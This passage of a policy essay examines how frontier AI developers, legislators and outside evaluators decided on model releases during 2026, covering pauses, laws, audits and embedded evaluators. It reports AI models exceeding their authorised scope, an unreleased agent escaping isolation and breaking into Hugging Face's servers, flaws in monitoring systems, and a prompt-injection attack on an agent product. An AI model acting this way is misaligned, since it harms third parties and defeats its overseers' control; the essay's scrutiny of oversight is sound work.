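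OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds from a document that largely dated from 2023. Revising rules written before such models existed is reasonable, but the revision would be more convincing if someone outside the company had to agree that the new rules were at least as strict.

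Astra had more outside scrutiny than the other models. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version, and Apollo Research and Gray Swan also ran tests. Some of their results were unfavourable, and OpenAI still made the final decision. The release also depends on the safeguards continuing to work, because the public version presumably still has the underlying ability. A jailbreak may make the functions that OpenAI withheld available again.

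OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved a planned release. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the decision among the year's incidents, dates it to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. Outside researchers can't repeat the tests on this model, as they can with Astra, because it never went on sale.

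This is probably the best evidence that a developer's internal tests can stop a product. It also shows a gap in the frameworks. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to behave. The Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. Staff therefore had to decide, without a firm published limit, how much unauthorised behaviour was too much.

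OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, whose alignment results were broadly similar to GPT-6 Astra's. Perhaps the practical standard was that a new model should behave about as well as the one already on sale. That standard prevents a sharp decline, but it can't establish that the older model was safe enough.

Anthropic made the opposite decision about Claude Opus 5.5, releasing it on 22 September after rating the risk from misalignment as low. The July version of its policy didn't generally require an outsider to confirm such a rating before release, and Anthropic had acknowledged in February that some of its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The low rating for this newer model may still be correct, but it is difficult to check unless the company also says how many serious incidents it would expect, and over how much use.

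### Pauses in training and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed their work on models that were far from release. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy, citing the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," the company wrote, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

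When OpenAI announced this pause, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Meanwhile, the company ran smaller experiments to test the models' behavior and safeguards. In its research clusters, it also stopped frontier models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. Help Net Security reports that safety and alignment work had priority in the move to the new environments. The 11-day halt in September followed another escape from isolation, so it was a response to a failure, not a planned review.

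On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks developers need to slow down enough to handle the most dangerous period safely. He rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He described the delay as a precaution, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that no security or safety incident prompted it.

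During the delay, Anthropic is moving well over 100 people to work on security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It is also setting up restricted computing environments to protect its most sensitive weights from theft. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January. Smaller research projects continue.

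Anthropic has put off the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it also won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety research. The two kinds of research may be hard to separate, since a better method of training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful.

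It is unclear how much the six-week delay to pretraining set Anthropic back. At METR's rate, the length of task that frontier models can complete grows by about 30% in that time, so a competitor that keeps working could gain a noticeable advantage. But starting pretraining later doesn't necessarily mean releasing the model later, because the company may save time at another stage.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't confirm either the original date or the new one. In a filing on 26 October, Anthropic told investors of a delay of more than a month, before it presented the decision to the public as a safety measure. It still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blog nevertheless accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. The filing supports Amodei's account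 of the delay, but it doesn't show that the extra time will make the next model safer.

### How much the record proves

The year's decisions to withhold models are hard to dismiss as publicity, because shelving GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a planned product, and keeping Mythos from the public for four months gave competitors time to catch up. But the public mostly hears about such decisions from the companies, which have less reason to publicise a close decision to go ahead. The known cases show that developers sometimes hold a model back, without showing how often they release one despite weak evidence of safety.

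The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index provides a broader comparison, covering nine developers. Using several expert graders reduces the influence of any one person's views, and a common list of indicators makes it easier to compare companies that describe their policies in different terms. But experts outside a company can grade only what it discloses or what others discover. For instance, they can see that OpenAI's managers can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but not how often they do.

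Developers can fairly object that policy grades may not reflect how companies act. Anthropic weakened its written promise in February but still restricted Mythos, while a company with a stricter policy might interpret it loosely when a launch is due. Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private, because a full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers.

These reasons don't justify keeping the reviewers' conclusions secret as well. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so more evidence about the models should become public. For each release, the company could also publish what its Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether management accepted it. This would reveal little of use to an attacker, and over several releases it would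 show whether the reviewers' advice affects the company's decisions.

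## What do governments require, and who checks the developer's claims?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get government approval before it releases a frontier model. Most of the laws in force require developers to publish or submit their own account of the risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a model off the market, and Congress is considering bills that would let US officials stop a release. Outsiders check some of developers' claims, but usually at the developer's invitation and on terms it helped to set.

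### Laws that require disclosure

The EU AI Act has the broadest reach, because it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

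The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice turns these duties into procedures. A company that signs the code gives its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also submits a report for each model by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases, explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office can question the report, but the company can launch the model before those questions are answered. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in July 2025, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

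In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). A year later, California passed a less strict disclosure law, SB 53, the first US law on frontier developers. It mainly covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. By the time such a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and describe what role outside evaluators played.

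Under SB 53, the state can seek a penalty from a company that doesn't follow its published framework, which makes a voluntary framework partly enforceable. The company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

According to Ziosi, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois measure is SB 315.

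| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations and offered in the EU | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Due by release | Notification to the Commission; for signatories, a framework and model report | Public framework and risk summary | Public safety framework |
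| Deadline for reporting incidents | Two to 15 days for signatories, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | The Commission, through the AI Office | The state attorney general, in court | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

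A company can satisfy a disclosure law without revealing much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and sees the first as written for the law and the second as "for real".

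A more specific weakness of incident reporting is that the definitions were written around physical harm and large losses. Under the EU Act, a serious incident must lead to an outcome such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks into a company's servers and takes its credentials may cause none of these. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package host. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason.

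California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count in some circumstances. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so the law probably did not require OpenAI to report it.

California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November, but under general state law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He counts 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits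 from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $200,000, though a court may count violations differently. That amount would be trivial for OpenAI, and a court order to monitor its agents and secure its test environments would have far more effect. But this kind of lawsuit comes after the harm, and the state has to prove its case.

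### Requirements for an outside audit

An audit requirement goes further than disclosure because someone outside the company has to check the company's account. The EU code calls for independent evaluators to test signatories' models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. SB 53 requires a developer to describe any outside evaluation but not to commission one.

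Two California bills are about auditors. As first introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, with certification giving developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither approach would give an auditor much influence over a release unless the developer also needed the auditor's approval.

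The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to undergo independent audits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published in June 2026, proposes requiring developers to issue regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

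The assignment system is the most useful part of the proposal. If a developer picks its own auditor and can pick another next year, a strict auditor risks losing the work even if nobody pressures it. If auditors were assigned, the developer would have much less influence over them.

For now, audits depend on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to ITPro, OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The companies choose who carries out those assessments.

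### Government testing before release

The US government tests models before release only if the developer agrees. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The administration drew up the framework in August but hasn't published it, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or what the testers look for.

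The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make testing compulsory. Before releasing a covered model, or re-releasing it after a substantial modification, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

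In general, the developer would then have to implement the NSA's recommendations before deployment. But if the government didn't finish the review in time, the developer could deploy anyway. An inconclusive review would therefore delay a release by at most two months, and only if the NSA used the extension.

The effect of such a deadline depends on how many reviewers the government has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body. Under that proposal too, developers could release a model once the deadline passed, and CAISI couldn't block the release even if it finished testing on time.

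A backlog could form quickly. If five developers each submitted a new or substantially modified model every two months, the government would receive 30 submissions a year. A team that reviews one model at a time and takes 30 days over each could finish about 12, and the other 18 would go on sale without a completed review. The government would need at least three such teams to keep up, and more if several developers submitted at once.

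Britain has no law specific to frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but the government's AI update that month listed no frontier AI bill.

### Powers to stop a model

The European Commission has the strongest power already in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so the Commission has to find the problem and then intervene. It also can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

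In the US, five proposals would give officials some power to stop a model.

| Proposal | Covers | Who decides | What could stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | The Commerce Secretary | An emergency order, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| American AI Security Act | Foundation models that Commerce Department rules would define | The NSA | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations, unless the review runs out of time |
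| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if others use them, earned at least $500 million the year before | The Homeland Security Department | An order to slow or shut down a system after an incident |
| Senate draft | The most advanced models | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | A judgement that the model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |

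The FRONTIER Act would cover the widest range of activity. Its emergency order could suspend development and internal use as well as deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In principle, such an order could have applied to the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, if the Commerce Secretary had known about the model and considered the risk catastrophic.

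The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have covered the July breach, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began in a test and involved a model that was not for sale. For incidents the bill does cover, a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

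Anthropic's draft bill sets thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, but the danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only one federal department could suspend a model. The firm observes that none of the incidents developers have disclosed caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. The bill concerns foreseeable harm rather than past harm, but without an example of such a disaster, the department would find it hard to convince a judge that one was imminent.

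The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have moved away from this, or at least changed the emphasis. In his essay of 30 November, he proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI-driven AI research, and a slower pace of development. He argues that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from liability for negligence.

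Preemption of state laws has also split the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would bar states from adding substantive duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published an outline that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

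None of these proposals had become law by early December. The Senate draft had no published text when Stan described it in September, and its negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Two of the negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz, will lose their positions as Senate majority leader and Commerce Committee chair when the new Congress meets in January. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

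Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes hearings and new bills likely, but not new laws. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House. Any federal requirement therefore needs Republican support. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than testing, pausing advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public from its risks.

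### What government testers bring

Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that because the US has only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing.

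CAISI has shown that government testers can find security flaws a developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on someone's behalf. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. Its testers then combined them with a prompt injection attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

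CAISI had early access to the product and learned how it was built before release, but it red-teamed the version that OpenAI had already released. A voluntary agreement does not oblige a developer to delay release until testers have finished.

Government funding also puts pressure on testers. A government that wants its AI industry to win may not want its testers to delay a product, and it can cut their budget or keep their results secret. The UK institute has published several findings that developers would not have welcomed, which is good evidence that it is independent of them. It is difficult to judge whether CAISI's current work is similarly independent, because the US administration has decided not to publish its framework.

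### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are supposed to see what testers working from outside can't. When Amodei proposed them in September, he said they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment, but the two companies have since set quite different terms.

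Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

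OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

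These restrictions make it hardest to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. An assessor with access to Slack and unrestricted access to staff might have heard about the agents' message board before the July breach, while one limited to agreed documents and approved interviews would have needed to know what to ask for.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
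| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Close to that of an internal risk team | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of the August risk report | Limited to that task | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
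| METR and Redwood Research, pilot at OpenAI | One person each for three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | A broad summary only, with no right to disclose redactions |

Under another unusual condition of its agreement, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi. This guards against publishing gossip as fact, but an employee's warning may never become public if the only other evidence is inside the company. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

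In the earlier pilot, a short visit was enough for METR and Redwood to find several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators haven't verified the fixes, so readers of the public summary have only OpenAI's assurance that the flaws are gone.

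Six people also can't read everything a frontier developer produces. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison makes the company look worse, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He still prefers the arrangement to having none. Another difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and their regulator can order the bank to change.

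### Who pays the evaluators

METR is the most common evaluator in these arrangements, so its funding matters. METR says in *Featured Research* that it doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. A developer can't cut METR's budget, but it can end the access that METR needs for much of this work.

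Anthropic's partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, is harder to defend as independent. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's requirements for evaluators, including having no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it. But Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty may do good technical work, but it would be assessing an important business partner of its owner, which Anthropic's own published proposals for compulsory evaluation seem to rule out.

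Developers also face a conflict, since an evaluator who works with several companies could carry secrets from one to another. Anthropic deals with this partly by isolating the embedded METR team, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

The underlying problem is that few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them move between these organisations. Among the contributors to Carnegie's study of SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI and a third now works for the Californian agency that receives incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge to regulators as well as companies, but they also mean that an evaluator may be assessing a future employer.

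### When an outside check disagreed

The clearest published disagreement between a developer and an outside reviewer is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic assessed the danger from automated research and development in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions poorly. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked a way in which AI could substantially accelerate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* says the reviewers could see some of the non-public evidence behind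 the report, partly because Anthropic had shared it during other projects. An outsider with only the published text could have questioned the survey, but would have known less about the other evidence for the conclusion.

The review showed only that the report hadn't established Anthropic's conclusion, not that the conclusion was false. METR then examined the question directly from 12 August to 29 October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff in a project separate from its embedded team. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers the results, published on 5 November. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. According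 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remain in control and mostly use the models as assistants.

Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The two therefore disagree less than they appear to, but the difference shows that access to unreleased models can change an evaluator's results. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to simply reflect the evaluators' expectations.

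The exact number matters because Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies only past the threshold set in its policy, a doubling in the speed of AI progress. The confidence interval includes values above and below two. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the report and the policy, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would publish its own analysis of whether it has. METR can contradict Anthropic in public, but Anthropic decides whether the promise applies.

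The published report is also hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. This is a serious argument, and it will apply to much of the evidence about automated research. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements.

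Redaction isn't always this extensive. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report noted. The report's subject probably explains the difference, since evidence that an agent might misbehave is less useful to a competitor than evidence of what makes research faster.

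That exercise also led METR to argue, in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model when it goes on public sale. The November findings support this, because the models that revealed the acceleration weren't on sale. Most of the US bills that require an assessment still tie it to a release, although the FRONTIER Act's audits and ongoing assessments could cover more than releases.

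### A standards body for the industry

Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would move some of these decisions from individual companies to a shared organisation. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for US brokerages. The developers discussing such a body haven't announced how it would work.

FINRA has powers and funding that today's AI evaluators lack. It writes rules for its members, examines them and can fine or expel them. Fees from the whole industry pay for much of its work, so no firm can choose its examiner or threaten to take its business elsewhere. A similar body for AI could hire more staff than METR has, give them access to every member and apply the same tests to each. It could also compare one developer's redactions with another's, since its examiners would see both.

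The weakness of an AI standards body would be that the companies with the most at stake also have the most expertise and money. If they controlled its board, they could agree on a standard that all of them already met. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission limits this risk by supervising FINRA and approving its rules. An AI standards body would need similar oversight from a government agency with enough technical staff, which again raises the problem of CAISI's limited capacity.

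Membership would also have to be compulsory. US law generally requires a brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion can put it out of business. An AI developer that didn't like a test result could leave a voluntary body and release the model anyway.

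## Should release wait until safety has been shown?

Developers should have to show that a system is acceptably safe before they release it if a failure could kill many people or cause irreversible damage. The case is much weaker for milder harms, because waiting can do more harm than it prevents. Any such rule needs a standard of evidence that a careful developer could meet, and existing laws mostly let developers set that standard themselves.

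### Why the developer should carry the burden

The argument runs as follows:

1. The developer knows more about its system than anyone else does.
2. Other people bear much of the harm if the system fails.
3. Nobody can undo some of these harms or compensate the victims.
4. Competition rewards developers that release early.
5. So when the evidence is inconclusive, the developer should have to wait.

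The developer has the training records, the failed tests and the unreleased models, so it can produce evidence more easily than a regulator can. Requiring it to show safety also gives it a reason to test, because running few tests would only delay its own release. If the government had to prove danger instead, a developer that ran few tests would leave the government with little evidence to use against it. But outside testers have found flaws that developers missed, and a hospital knows its own wards better than any AI company does. The developer's knowledge is therefore a good reason to make it supply the evidence, but not to let it judge whether the evidence is enough.

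Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to its servers. An opinion essay on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, connects this kind of harm to limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The essay defends that privilege only where insurance, regulation or compensation covers the harm a firm does to others. It leaves out that outsiders also receive much of the benefit, as when a patient who never pays the developer gets a better diagnosis because her doctor used a new model.

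Compensation requires a surviving victim and a company with enough money to pay. A large developer could cover the costs of a data breach, but no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, so a right to sue afterwards is of little use. This is the strongest premise for requiring evidence of safety before release, but it covers only harms too large to compensate, such as those from biological weapons, agents that escape permanently and perhaps the largest cyberattacks, and not those from a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

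Competition does seem to reward haste. In OpenAI's 30 November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade. About 80% of that is non-cancellable, so the company owes roughly $41 billion a year whether or not it has a new model to sell.

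Competition can reward caution too. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He still thinks the commercial race to the bottom is very real. A rule that binds every developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, which one company's example can't do.

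Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if waiting prevents more harm than it causes. That depends on what the developer can learn while it waits.

### What other safety regimes can measure

In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's June framework, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, including the power to block or reverse a release.

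A drug regulator reviews one fixed compound, at a stated dose, for a stated illness. Researchers compare outcomes in patients who take it with outcomes in similar patients who don't. The drug also can't detect that it is being tested. Even so, approval doesn't prove that a drug is free of rare dangers. If 3,000 patients take it and none has a particular side effect, that side effect could still occur in one in 1,000 patients, by the 3/*n* rule. Regulators accept this uncertainty because they weigh the remaining risk against the benefit to the patient, and because they can withdraw the drug.

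Aircraft makers can't rule out very rare failures with test flights alone, so they also measure how often parts fail, work out from the design how those failures would combine, and add backups. Nuclear engineers can similarly trace many of the ways a reactor core could overheat and put physical barriers in the way. AI developers have no equivalent, because a model isn't an assembly of parts with known failure rates. AI testing is closest to a drug trial, but a trial sets the illness and dose in advance, while people who use a model decide what to use it for and how much.

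These regimes also took decades to mature. Semafor compares today's AI to the aircraft of the 1920s, which let people fly but were dangerous. The United States began certifying aircraft in that decade, long before flying was as safe as it is now. It has required evidence that new medicines are safe since 1938 and evidence that they work since 1962. Common Dreams points out that Congress required federal licences when it opened nuclear power to private industry in 1954. Yet the first full estimate of the probability of a serious reactor accident appeared in 1975.

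Licensing therefore doesn't have to wait for good measurement. For two decades, nuclear regulators relied on cautious design rules, and AI regulators could likewise require containment and monitoring before anyone can estimate a model's risk. But those older industries became safe largely by investigating accidents that society could survive. Semafor observes that if AI could one day escape human control, it would be the first technology for which learning from accidents is too dangerous.

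The essay on Common Dreams claims that licensing made the pharmaceutical, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. This is convincing for medicines and aircraft, but less so for nuclear power. American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades after the 1970s, and economists still argue about how much regulation contributed to this.

### When a delay is worth its cost

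Suppose a model has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would cause $100 billion of harm. If the developer releases it untested, the expected harm is $2 billion. If the developer can cheaply repair the faults it finds, a test that catches 60% of such faults reduces the expected harm by $1.2 billion, which justifies delaying the release at a cost of $1 billion. A test that catches only 40% reduces it by $0.8 billion, less than the cost of the delay.

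In general, a test is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of the fault, *d* is the share of such faults the test catches, *H* is the harm the fault would do, and *C* is the loss from delay.

| Share of faults the test catches | Expected harm prevented | Worth a $1 billion delay? | Chance of the fault after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.8 billion | No | 1.2% |
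| 50% | $1.0 billion | Breaks even | 1.0% |
| 60% | $1.2 billion | Yes | 0.8% |
| 95% | $1.9 billion | Yes | 0.1% |

The last column shows why requiring a test is different from requiring a demonstration of safety. Out of 1,000 such models, 20 would have the fault. A test that catches 60% of faults would pass eight of the faulty models along with the 980 sound ones, so a model that passes still has a 0.8% chance of being faulty. If people would accept at most a 0.1% chance, the developer should run this test but can't release the model just because it passes. The developer would need a test that catches about 95% of faults.

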